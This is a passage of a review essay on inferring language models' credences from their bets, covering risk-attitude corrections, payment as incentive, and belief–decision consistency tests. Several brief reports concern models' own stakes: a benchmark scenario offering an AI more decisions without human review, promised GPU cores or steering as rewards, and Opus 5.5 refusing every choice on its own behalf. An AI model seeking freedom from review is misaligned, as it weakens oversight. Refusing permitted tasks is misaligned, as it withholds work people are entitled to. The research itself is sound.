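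In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest option 86 percent of the time in the loss version and 1 percent in the gain version. In a story about a border dispute, they chose the middle option 75 percent of the time in the loss version and 32 percent in the gain version. A story about a corporate merger showed almost no difference. In a story about changing careers, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe option 87 percent of the time in the loss version and 42 percent in the gain version.

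Payne concludes that prospect theory often predicts the models' choices and that context explains much of the rest. The championship result is weaker evidence for prospect theory than it looks. The score is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, but the team trails by 15 points in the loss version. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to gamble when far behind, whatever her attitude to losses. GPT-4o's response included this reason, stating that a cautious approach was unlikely to change the outcome. The border dispute is a fairer comparison because its two versions describe much the same situation.

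None of this contradicts a λ close to 1. No option in these stories mixes a gain with a loss, so λ multiplies every loss equally and does not affect the choice. The stories test curvature. If α is below 1, a chooser prefers a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value, but prefers a gamble to a sure loss with the same expected value.

When Payne removed the stories and presented the options in mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 reported indifference in all but 4 of 400 answers. He attributes the bias to the language of the stories. But o3's reasoning assumes a linear value function, which makes indifference the correct answer. When he required a choice, both models took the sure option in all 399 usable answers. Most of the models Marks and Vollberg tested also preferred the sure amount when it equaled the gamble's expected value. A model that maximizes expected value and breaks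 ties by taking the sure option would do the same, and it would never refuse a bet worth 0.8 points.

### From lotteries to bets on facts

None of these five studies also offered bets on facts, so it is an open question whether a model's risk attitude in lotteries carries over to such bets. Buchanan and Foster point out that people's risk attitudes differ between domains. Payne's results suggest the same is true of models, since options with identical payoffs produced opposite patterns in stories about sport and stories about careers.

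Bets on facts also differ from lotteries because the model isn't told the odds. A model that avoids unknown odds, as most of the small models in *Sparks of Rationality* did, may bet on a coin but refuse to bet on an election. A correction for risk attitude based on coin bets would then still underestimate the model's credence about the election.

A model's measured risk tolerance also depends on the prompt. Wang, Li and Chen gave their six models a 13-question risk-tolerance questionnaire from personal finance. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 22.7 under a neutral prompt, which counts as average, but 44.6 under prompts with a risk-taking tone and 15.9 under cautious ones. This is partly because the model follows the prompt, and scores under a given prompt were fairly stable across runs. But a bet on a medical question may unintentionally set a cautious tone.

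A researcher can check for some of this without fitting a formula. In one conversation, she offers the model the 2:1 bet on a wheel with a 60 percent chance of winning. In another, she offers the same bet on the event that the model says is 60 percent likely. If the model accepts the first bet and refuses the second, loss aversion is a poor explanation, because the possible loss is the same in both. The remaining explanations are a dislike of unknown odds, a different reaction to the subject, and a credence that isn't 0.6.

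### Correcting an inferred credence

Payment in chances of a prize would make a correction for risk attitude unnecessary, and some tests leave the utility function open. With ordinary bets, the researcher has to measure the attitude and allow for it. Suppose a model starts accepting bets on an event when the prize reaches r for a possible loss of 1. At that point, under prospect theory, the two sides of the bet balance:

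w(p) × r^α = λ × w(1 − p)

The weights w(p) and w(1 − p) have the same denominator, so their ratio is (p/(1 − p))^γ. Rearranging gives the odds that correspond to the model's credence:

p/(1 − p) = (λ/r^α)^(1/γ)

Suppose Qwen2.5 32B switches at r = 2. If it maximized expected points, its credence would be 33 percent. With the parameters from the lotteries with numerical chances, λ/r^α is 1.213/1.514, or 0.801. Raising this to the power 1/0.867 gives odds of 0.775, which correspond to a credence of 44 percent.

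The correction is only as accurate as its parameters. Wang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a set of phrases, then replaced some of the percentages with those phrases and estimated the parameters again. In the table, K is the safer lottery in each pair and U is the riskier one. The credences come from the formula above.

| Where phrases replaced numbers | α | λ | γ | Credence if the model switches at 2:1 | Acceptable fit |
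|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 44% | Yes |
| K, in gain-only pairs | 0.569 | 1.340 | 0.778 | 47% | Yes |
| K, in all pairs | 0.564 | 0.953 | 0.812 | 37% | Yes |
| U, in all pairs | 0.647 | 2.013 | 0.614 | 60% | No |
| Both, in all pairs | 0.607 | 1.815 | 0.664 | 57% | No |

Suppose the model had stated 60 percent. A researcher who relied on the first row would conclude that its bets reflect a credence of 44 percent and report a mismatch. She would report perfect agreement if she relied on the fourth row. The bets are the same in both cases, and only the wording of some unrelated lotteries differs.

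Under Wang and colleagues' criteria, she should discard the last two rows, but the other three still leave a range of 10 points. The statistical uncertainty is much smaller, since moving λ across its 95 percent confidence interval in the first row changes the credence only from 42 to 46 percent. Repeating the same lotteries many times makes the estimate precise for one wording but doesn't show how much another wording would change it.

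Some of the shift may come from a poor choice of phrases. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10 and 90 percent, but the model's earlier choices implied probabilities of about 46 and 98 percent for those phrases. Wang and colleagues rescaled these to 32 and 68 percent for the fitting, but the lottery presented to the model still had two outcomes whose implied chances added up to 144 percent. Better-matched phrases might give more stable parameters.

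Researchers can also set a model's risk attitude through training instead of measuring the one it already has. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and measured 0.000087 on portfolios it hadn't seen. They also trained a more risk-averse version toward 0.0045 and measured 0.0046. Training also nearly eliminated the preference for one label over the other. A reliably risk-neutral model would need no correction, but someone would first have to show that neutrality learned on portfolios extends to bets on facts, and that the training hadn't altered the credences.

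Betting on both sides of the question is cheaper. Let r′ be the prize at which the model starts accepting bets *against* the event. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains and utility is otherwise linear, then r = λ(1 − p)/p and r′ = λp/(1 − p). Dividing the second by the first removes λ:

r′/r = (p/(1 − p))²

This separates the two choosers from the start, who both switch at 2 when betting on the event. The one with a credence of one third and no loss aversion accepts bets against the event from 0.5 upward, while the one with a credence of 0.6 and a λ of 3 accepts them only from 4.5 upward.

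With curvature and probability weighting, the odds become (r′/r)^(α/2γ), so those parameters still matter, but much less. For a model that switches at 2 and 4.5, the five rows of the table imply credences between 57 and 61 percent. A general reluctance to bet also cancels if it raises both switch points by the same proportion. The method assumes that the model treats the event and its negation as opposites and values a point equally whichever way the event turns out. It would still misestimate the credence of a forecaster with a stake in the result, like the Democrat in Tsakas's example.

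## Whether anything is at stake for the model

Correcting bets for risk attitude assumes that winning points matters to the model. If it doesn't, the fitted parameters describe only how the model writes about points. Economists have a similar worry about people's answers to hypothetical questions, so they pay participants according to their choices.

### Why economists pay their subjects

According to the economist Vernon Smith's *induced value theory*, payment gives people preferences that the experimenter knows, since she can't observe the ones they already have. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reprints the instructions from a classic market experiment in which sellers trade an unnamed commodity. If a seller's information sheet puts the cost of two units at $190 and she sells them for $100 each, she makes $10. The commodity has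 no other use, so the experimenter determines its value to her.

Rewarding subjects for their choices works under three conditions. Subjects must always prefer more of the reward to less (monotonicity), the reward must depend on their choices in a way they understand (salience), and it must outweigh their other motives, such as boredom or a wish to please the experimenter (dominance). Cash meets these conditions better than course credit, which some students don't care about. Economists also forbid deception, because people who doubt that they will be paid have less reason to choose carefully.

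Researchers disagree about how much real money changes people's choices. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* cites several studies, including one by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, as evidence that most people take considerably fewer risks when the money is real. Wang, Yao and colleagues call the evidence on real and hypothetical payment inconclusive. The size of the stakes can matter too, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes its effects on people as usually modest. Someone who bets more cautiously with real money may be just as confident as when the bet was hypothetical, so these findings don't show that hypothetical bets misrepresent people's credences.

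### What could count as a consequence

Most studies of models use points or imaginary money, such as the invented currency that three models staked on their predictions. Points buy nothing, but telling a model to maximize them may partly replace payment, because developers train models to follow instructions. An employee may similarly try to meet a target that doesn't affect her salary. Experiments that vary the points lost for a wrong answer depend on models pursuing points when told to.

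A model's choice can have real consequences by making or losing money for someone else, and some models already make trades that do this. Extra computing power or a change to the model's later behavior would affect the model more directly, but usually only after the conversation in which it made the choice. If each conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein holds, the winnings would then go to a different agent from the one that made the choice.

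It's also unclear which consequences a model would want more of. In one scenario from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averaged 45. If more autonomy is always better, this is extreme risk aversion. But Opus 5 wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake, in which case autonomy fails the monotonicity condition and can't serve as payment. (A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice, as the paper notes.)

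Reward during training changes a model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not the model has any preference about its score. A scoring rule used in training can therefore change later answers directly, while one announced in a prompt affects them only if the model responds to the announcement. Sun and colleagues trained a model on hail forecasts by scoring its stated probabilities in roughly this way, but its decisions in a separate conversation improved much less than those probabilities did.

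### Promises of computing power, steering and money

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* tested whether promised consequences change how models gamble. Nine models chose between a sure number of tokens (game tokens, not units of text) and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers varied the sure amount and estimated the point at which each model switched from gambling to taking it. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens or fewer and takes the sure amount when it is 10 or more has a switch point of about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral.

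The models chose on behalf of themselves, a person or another AI. At first, the tokens had no stated use, but five of the nine models were still more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3's switch point fell from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a person, and Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98.

The researchers then added a short explanation of what the final number of tokens would determine. More tokens meant more GPU cores, the processors that models run on, in some prompts and stronger steering of later responses toward helpful and aligned behavior in others. When the model chose for a person, each token was worth $10. The table shows how many tokens each explanation moved the switch point. Negative numbers mean more caution, and "none" means no statistically reliable shift.

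| Model | GPU cores for itself | Steering of itself | Money for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51 | −1.06 | none |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29 | −0.73 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | none | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | −0.32 | none |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | none | none | −0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | none | −0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | none | unusable | −0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | none | none | none |
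| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none | none |

GLM-5.2 became more cautious when the cores or the steering were for another AI, so GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that never responded. Of the 42 shifts across all usable comparisons, 20 were reliable, and 18 of those were toward the sure amount.

The researchers wanted to know whether the implied value of the tokens would change behavior, and they did not try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the promised consequences. An outside team couldn't have kept the steering promise for a closed model such as Opus 5, because steering here means altering a model's internal activity as it runs. The experiment therefore compares tokens with a stated use to tokens without one, and neither kind had real consequences.

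A shift doesn't show that the model cares about the consequence. The prompts gave no exchange rate for cores or steering, so a model might reasonably assume that the first few cores help more than later ones, which would justify more caution. It might also have learned from human writing that people become careful when something important is at stake. The shifts were also small. The researchers separately measured how Opus 5 responds to gambles described only by numbers and used those responses to predict its results with tokens. All eight results differed from the predictions by less than 4 percent of the gamble's range.

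The absence of a shift is just as hard to interpret, because a model that wanted GPU cores very much, and valued each one equally, would still switch at 9.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices are as consistent with that preference as with complete indifference to what the tokens buy, so risk attitude is a poor way to detect whether anything is at stake for the model.

The same paper also told models directly how real the tokens were by adding one of 31 sentences to a basic token gamble. Some of these sentences said that the tokens were hypothetical, that they were real, or that they had no use. Excluding the fifth of the wordings that varied most, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had the same switch point for every remaining wording, while Opus 5's varied by up to 0.91 tokens. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, provides no evidence about its own stakes because it refused every request to choose on its own behalf,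 even when the tokens had no stated use.

### Removing the payment and changing the stakes

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested whether announcing a payment makes choices more consistent. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each divided 100 points between two assets in 25 rounds. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to be that one. The number of dollars per point varied between rounds. The prompt told the model that one randomly chosen round would determine its payoff.

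The researchers scored the choices with the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 if some utility function fits all of them. A score of 0.95 means the contradictions among the choices disappear if we allow the chooser to waste 5 percent of its budget in each round. With the payment rule in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000, Qwen 0.980 and Llama 0.953. Removing the rule lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.004 and did not substantially change the others.

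This is weak evidence that payment doesn't matter, because the index measures only consistency. A model could take many more risks without the payment rule and still score 1, as long as it did so consistently. Two of the models also had no room to improve.

Raising the stakes had a larger effect on Qwen. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, its score fell to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. If the payoffs had worked as incentives, we would expect its score to rise, because a wrong choice would give up more points. Under the logit model, for example, dividing the payoffs of the 0.8-point bet by ten lowers the chance of accepting it from 69 to 52 percent, and multiplying them by ten raises it to more than 99.9 percent. Qwen's choices got worse as the stated payoffs grew, perhaps because it had trouble with the larger numbers.

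Newer models respond to stake size more as people do. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered gambles with average values from $10 to $10 million. At the smallest stakes, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk, and this rose to about 15 percent at the largest. Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8. Holt and Laury found that people paid real money also become more risk averse as the stakes rise. But these models were no more likely to receive $10 million than $10, so they were responding to the number in the prompt. A risk correction measured with small imaginary stakes may therefore be wrong for large ones.

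Han and colleagues tested whether language models play the prisoner's dilemma differently when all the penalties are multiplied by the same factor. In standard theory this should have no effect, because it only changes the units. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, each played ten rounds against a copy of itself. Before scaling, the penalty was 2 each if both players cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Over 10,000 games in five languages, the scaling substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models.

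The prediction of no effect holds only if a player cares about nothing except the penalties. Suppose that a player would feel bad about betraying a partner, and that this is worth 3 penalty points to her whatever the scale. Against a partner who cooperates, defecting saves her 2 points at the original scale, so she cooperates. At ten times the scale it saves her 20, so she defects. The prompts described a criminal interrogation and told each model that it was cooperative or selfish, so they gave models reasons to weigh something besides the penalties. Even so, models that react to a change of units in opposite ways give us little reason to treat the stated numbers as their utilities. (Some of the differences between languages may come from the Arabic and Chinese prompts, which listed penalties but told the model to maximize a reward.)

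*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) found that offering models pay made no detectable difference to their accuracy. The researchers gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and copying distorted text. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, which nobody received, and another said there was no pay. Accuracy was 68.6 percent with the promise and 68.1 percent without it, a difference of about 18 answers in 3,680. When the prompts also told the models that they were human participants, accuracy was 68.6 percent with or without the promise.

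Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed process. This is doubtful for reasoning models, which can write more or less before they answer, although a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer left them little room to write more. The result is also compatible with the shifts in gambling. A promise of money can't help a model read distorted text if it already reads as accurately as it can, but it can change which of two reasonable options the model picks.

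### Two views of a bet without stakes

On one view, a bet without real stakes is just another verbal report. Someone who says "I'd bet $100 on it" hasn't risked anything. A model that picks option A has also only produced text, and its training data includes many descriptions of how people bet. Herrmann and Levinstein's doubts about paying models support this view.

On the other view, the value of a bet as evidence depends on whether the choice and the stated probability come from the same state. If the two move together over many cases in separate contexts, as in the test Yamin and colleagues use, they probably share a source, regardless of the model's preferences. Payment gives people a reason to report honestly, but a model may not need one. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to report untruthfully because they may lack a utility function of their own. But training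 can distort stated probabilities without any intent to deceive, and announcing a payment may not correct the distortion.

The second view seems right that a match across contexts is evidence of a shared state, even when nothing is at stake. But that state may not be the model's own credence. A novelist whose character thinks a ship will probably sink can state the character's odds one day and choose her bets the next, and the two will agree because both depend on his idea of the character. He may not share her belief, and he wouldn't bet his own savings on it. A model's bets might similarly reflect a prediction of what a sensible person would think.

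### An experiment that would separate them

To test whether real consequences change a model's choices, the experimenter has to give the model evidence that the consequences are real, or train it on them. Making the same promise in two identical prompts and keeping it only once would not work, because the model would have no information that distinguishes them and its choices could differ only by chance.

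One way to give the model a stake in its bets would be to settle them in something it needs for a task it is already doing. Suppose a model is repairing a program and has a limited number of calls to a testing tool. The experimenter offers it bets on unrelated factual questions, with tool calls as the stakes, and shows it its balance of calls changing after some practice bets. In a comparison condition, the model gets the same bets but sees that the balance never changes. Each bet starts from a fresh copy of the half-finished task, and the model states its probabilities in separate copies.

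Betting on both sides of each question would separate a change in caution from a change in credence. Suppose that, when nothing is at stake, the model switches at 2 when betting on an event and at 4.5 when betting against it, like the earlier chooser with a credence of 0.6 and a λ of 3. If the switch points rise to 3 and 6.75 when the tool calls are real, λ is 4.5 and the credence is still 0.6, so the model has become more cautious but not less confident. If both switch points are 3 instead, λ is still 3 but the credence has fallen to 0.5. Credence changes like this over many questions would support the first view, because the bets without stakes would not have reflected the credences behind the real ones. If the credences stayed the same and continued to match the stated probabilities, the novelist explanation would be much less plausible.

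If a model uses its tool calls carefully and keeps working until its program runs, it is acting as though the calls have value. The functional reading of credence requires only that behavior, so it can apply even if, as a skeptic could argue, the model doesn't want to finish the program.

None of the four studies makes this comparison. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* comes closest by varying the promised consequences, but it states the odds of every gamble, so the models' choices don't reveal their credences. The other three vary payment or stakes but don't ask the models for a probability to compare with their choices.

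## Tests that need no assumption about what the model wants

A researcher who doesn't know what a model wants, or whether it wants anything, can still test whether its stated probabilities fit its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, asked models how likely a patient was to have some condition and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient had it. They then checked whether any stable set of preferences could connect the two answers. (This was the February version of the paper they later renamed *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.)

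### A nearly rational chooser

Even a chooser with definite credences sometimes takes the worse option, so the tests have to allow for mistakes. In the later version of the paper, a near-rational chooser has an expected utility v(a) for each action a and takes that action with probability q(a). These probabilities maximize

Σ q(a) × v(a) − C(q)

The sum is largest when the chooser always takes the best action. The penalty C depends only on the choice probabilities and can make the chooser spread its choices over several actions. One common form of C leads to the logit formula. The tests work for any C whose graph curves upward everywhere, so researchers don't need to know its exact form.

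Utility depends only on the action and the patient's true condition, and C is the same for every patient. So if the chooser has the same credence about two patients, it chooses each action with the same probability for both, however much the patients differ in other ways. Researchers can test two consequences of this.

*Sufficiency* means that once we know the credence, we learn nothing more about the outcome from the choice. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease, and 60 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 50 patients and rules it out in the other 150. If its credence is 0.3 for every patient, about 30 percent of each group should be ill, or 15 of the 50 and 45 of the 150. If 30 patients in each group are ill instead, the rates are 60 and 20 percent, and the model must have used information that its stated probability left out. Sufficiency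 doesn't require the stated probability to be calibrated. If half of the 200 patients were ill, it would require only that about half of each group be ill.

*Monotonicity* means that choices move in one direction as the credence rises. A model violates it if it diagnoses the disease in 10 percent of patients when its stated probability is 20 percent, in 60 percent when it is 50 percent, and in 40 percent when it is 80 percent. The rule is less obvious when the model can also defer, because a sensible chooser might defer most often at intermediate credences. Let d(a) be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The average of d, weighted by how often the model takes each action, must never fall as the credence rises. In this invented example, d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the disease out.

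| Stated probability | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | Average of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.175 |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.550 |
| 80% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.875 |

The researchers don't know the model's real values of d, so they have a computer search for any values that make the average rise.

Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency also holds for a chooser with loss aversion and distorted probability weights. Both change which action a given credence leads to, but the choice still depends on the patient only through the credence. Risk attitude therefore can't explain a failure of the sufficiency test.

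### What passing would leave open

Yamin and colleagues also prove that if a model's answers meet both conditions, some near-rational chooser whose credences equal the stated probabilities would produce the same pattern of answers. This shows only that the model could be such a chooser, since even the agent that reports and acts at random meets both conditions. A stricter monotonicity test requires the average of d to rise whenever the choice frequencies change. Random fluctuations would rarely pass this test across several groups of patients.

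Neither test checks the scale of the stated probabilities. A model that always stated half its credence would pass both, because halving keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information. A model that always swapped the probabilities of illness and health would also pass, because the tests allow any utility function, including one that rewards wrong diagnoses. Passing therefore suggests that the stated probability contains the same information as the credence, but doesn't show that the two are equal. To check that, researchers need decisions with known thresholds, so they must again make assumptions about the model's preferences.

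### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real records, and the other two sets came from probability networks built by an expert in pediatric medicine. For each task they drew 200 cases and ran each one five times. They asked the model whether it could decide and what it would decide if it had to. They counted "no" to the first question as deferring.

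All 16 combinations of a model and a task failed the sufficiency test, but how badly Llama 4 Scout failed depends on the measure. In the later version of the paper, adding the model's choice to its stated probability cut the error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15 percent for Llama and 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In the February version, adding the outcome to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the choice by 6 percent for Llama, 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 12 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, averaged over the four tasks.

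The February version also repeated the test with the patient's full description included in the prediction. Knowing the outcome still improved the prediction of the choice in 12 of the 16 combinations, which Yamin and colleagues take as a remaining inconsistency between belief and decision. But the models were given only the description, so the outcome can't help to predict the choice once the description is fully accounted for, however the model makes its decisions. The remaining improvement must come from the prediction program, which had only 200 cases to learn how the description affects the choice.

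The failures without the description need a different explanation, which could be variation between runs. Suppose that half the patients are of type A, of whom 70 percent are ill, and half are of type B, of whom 30 percent are ill. The model gives the right estimate for a patient's type in 80 percent of runs and the estimate for the other type in 20 percent. It always diagnoses the disease when its current estimate is 70 percent and rules it out when its estimate is 30 percent. Among patients for whom it stated 70 percent in one conversation, 68 percent of those it diagnosed in a separate conversation are ill, compared with 50 percent of those it didn't diagnose. The model therefore fails the sufficiency test even though it acts on its current estimate every time.

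The real models' stated probabilities for the same case did vary across runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Averaging the five stated probabilities for each case before testing would remove some of this noise and show how much of the failure the noise causes.

Poor calibration does not explain the violation. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities against the outcomes, their measure of the violation rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. This is not very surprising, because recalibration that keeps different probabilities distinct can't affect sufficiency, and their method merges neighboring values, which discards information.

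The models did better on monotonicity. In the later version, choices moved strictly with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations. The February version compared the actions in pairs and counted only statistically significant reversals. GPT-5 with high reasoning had none. The balance between diagnosing and ruling out reversed significantly only for Llama on diabetes, and most of the other reversals involved deferring. Models may defer for reasons that a single probability doesn't capture. For example, a patient with several conflicting signs and a patient about whom little is known might both have a 50 percent chance of illness, but it would be reasonable to defer more often on the second.

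### Changing the announced score

A credence should not depend on how someone will use it. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the same probabilities again with three other prompts. In two of them, they told the models that their answers would be scored, by squared error in one and absolute error in the other. In the third, they told the models to start from how common the condition is and update on the evidence. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the stated probabilities moved from those under the standard prompt, averaged over the four tasks. The first column gives the standard deviation across runs of the standard prompt.

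| Model | Across runs | Squared error | Absolute error | Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

For every model except Llama, announcing the squared error changed the answers about as much as running the standard prompt again. People often do worse on tests of this kind. In an experiment that Yamin and colleagues cite, more than half of the human subjects failed such a test.

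The absolute-error results are also evidence about whether announced payments work as incentives. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who reports r expects an error of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, which is smallest at r = 1, so she should claim certainty. If a model's usual answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, following this incentive would move them by about 29 points on the same measure. GPT-5 with high reasoning moved by 6.3, less than its variation between runs. Evidently, it either kept reporting its estimate instead of minimizing the announced error or failed to infer that exaggerating would reduce that error. In either case, when a model answers honestly under an announced proper scoring rule, researchers can't assume that the announcement is the reason.

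Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence, using a rule called the *law of iterated expectation*. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40 percent chance of heart disease before seeing one of the results from a heart scan. It thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the result will be abnormal, and it would put the disease at 60 percent if it were abnormal and 30 percent if it were not. Its current probability should then be

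0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.375

so it is off by 2.5 points, or about 6 percent of its stated probability. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a standard statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, and the models whose choices fitted their probabilities well were not reliably more coherent. A bookmaker's profit against a model's stated probabilities is therefore a poor guide to whether the model acts on them.

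### One hidden number for sixteen answers

If a single stated probability is a noisy measure of a credence, several answers together should measure it better. Smolin and Wilder based their September 2026 study on this idea, asking a model 16 questions per case about 500 cases each in kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one as a choice of five verbal ratings and one as a choice of five ranges. The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no guidance about when to act, and the other 12 used three equivalent forms with four thresholds for acting in each.

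Their model assumes a hidden number z between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the degree of belief. Given z, the 16 answers are independent of one another, so z has to account for everything they have in common. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability of acting follows

ln[P(act)/(1 − P(act))] = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln[z/(1 − z)]

where βⱼ is positive, so acting becomes more likely as z rises. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the odds of acting, e^αⱼ × (z/(1 − z))^βⱼ. Suppose that β is 2 and e^α is 4 for the 2:1 bet. At z = 0.6 the odds are 4 × 1.5² = 9, so the model accepts the bet 90 percent of the time. At z = 0.2 they are 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and it accepts 20 percent of the time. It accepts half the time at z = 1/3, the threshold for someone who maximizes expected points.

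The stated probability follows a beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. The distribution's mean is z, and a larger φ keeps stated probabilities closer to z. With φ = 23, for example, a hidden value of z = 0.6 produces stated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.1. This part of the model puts z on a probability scale. The verbal ratings and the ranges follow a formula similar to the one for the decisions, but with several cut-off points instead of one.

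If the formulas are flexible enough, a single number can encode any set of 16 answers, since someone could number every possible set and call that number a belief. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring each answer to move in one direction with z. They also tried a version with two hidden numbers and another with more flexible curves, and neither predicted the answers noticeably better. If models had a separate level of caution for each case, unrelated to how likely they thought the event was, the second number should have improved the predictions.

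### How well the hidden number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They learned the parameters from one set of cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions to predict the probability answers.

They measured success by *concordance*, the share of pairs ranked correctly by the predictions, where each pair is two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models had concordances of about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in their answers. The less capable models scored much lower.

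A harder test was to predict decisions of a kind that the fitting had not included. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for every form of decision:

ln[P(act)/(1 − P(act))] = α + β × (ln[z/(1 − z)] − ln[τ/(1 − τ)])

Here τ is the threshold implied by the instructions, and α and β are the same throughout. The formula could then be fitted to error costs and explicit thresholds in two domains and used to predict bets in the third. For the most capable models, these predictions were very accurate and explained about 60 to 80 percent of the variance. They were much worse for the weaker models. Predicting bets in an unfamiliar domain is better evidence of a credence than predicting familiar decisions, because a separate habit for each type of question wouldn't carry over.

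A single stated probability was often almost as informative as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder compared how far each raised concordance above 0.5. If concordance were 0.95 with all the other answers and 0.92 with the stated probability alone, the stated probability would recover 0.42/0.45, or 93 percent, of the predictive performance. In the best models it recovered over 90 percent, and in weak models considerably less. So asking a strong model for a probability gives a good measure of whatever its decisions have in common.

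Smolin and Wilder also ran a sufficiency check, with z in place of the stated probability. Their measure of leftover information about the outcome, which would be 25 percent in the example of the 200 patients, averaged below 5 percent for highly capable models. This supports the view that noise in single stated probabilities caused part of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. But the comparison is imperfect, because Smolin and Wilder tested newer models and estimated z partly from the same decisions that the check examined.

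### The same decision in three forms

Concordance depends only on the order of the cases, so a model could score well while acting at the wrong thresholds. Smolin and Wilder tested the thresholds separately, using three decisions that are equivalent for a chooser who maximizes expected points. For a threshold of 10 percent, they told the model in one prompt to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 10 percent. In another, they told it that missing a case was 9 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, they offered it a bet that won 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not.

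The fitted threshold is the value of z at which the model acts half the time. Smolin and Wilder show these thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's were closest to what the instructions called for and nearly the same in all three forms. The weaker models' thresholds varied with the form and were often higher for bets, perhaps because of risk aversion.

These results suggest how a model could state 60 percent, refuse a bet at 2:1 and still have a credence. If its fitted threshold for that bet were 65 percent, it would usually refuse at 60 percent and accept at 80, and the same hidden number would predict both choices. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the less capable models can have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. A weak model may not choose by first producing its stated probability and then applying the rule in the prompt.

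That interpretation is plausible for a model whose choices in all three forms rise clearly with z, but less convincing where the relationship is weak. Because the formula has a free threshold for each form and each payoff, it can fit almost any consistent error in using the odds. The thresholds can't be adjusted to fit new forms of decision, and the predictions for those were poor for the weaker models. Someone who knew such a model's hidden number would know which patients it was more likely to bet on, but could easily be wrong about whether it would take a particular bet.

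### Why the betting experiments found larger gaps

These results look hard to reconcile with those of Pal and colleagues, whose models bet at most 79 percent of the time on the side that their own probabilities implied. Newer models are part of the explanation. Pal and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are closer to the weak end of Smolin and Wilder's range. But they also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much stronger, and it didn't exceed 79 percent either.

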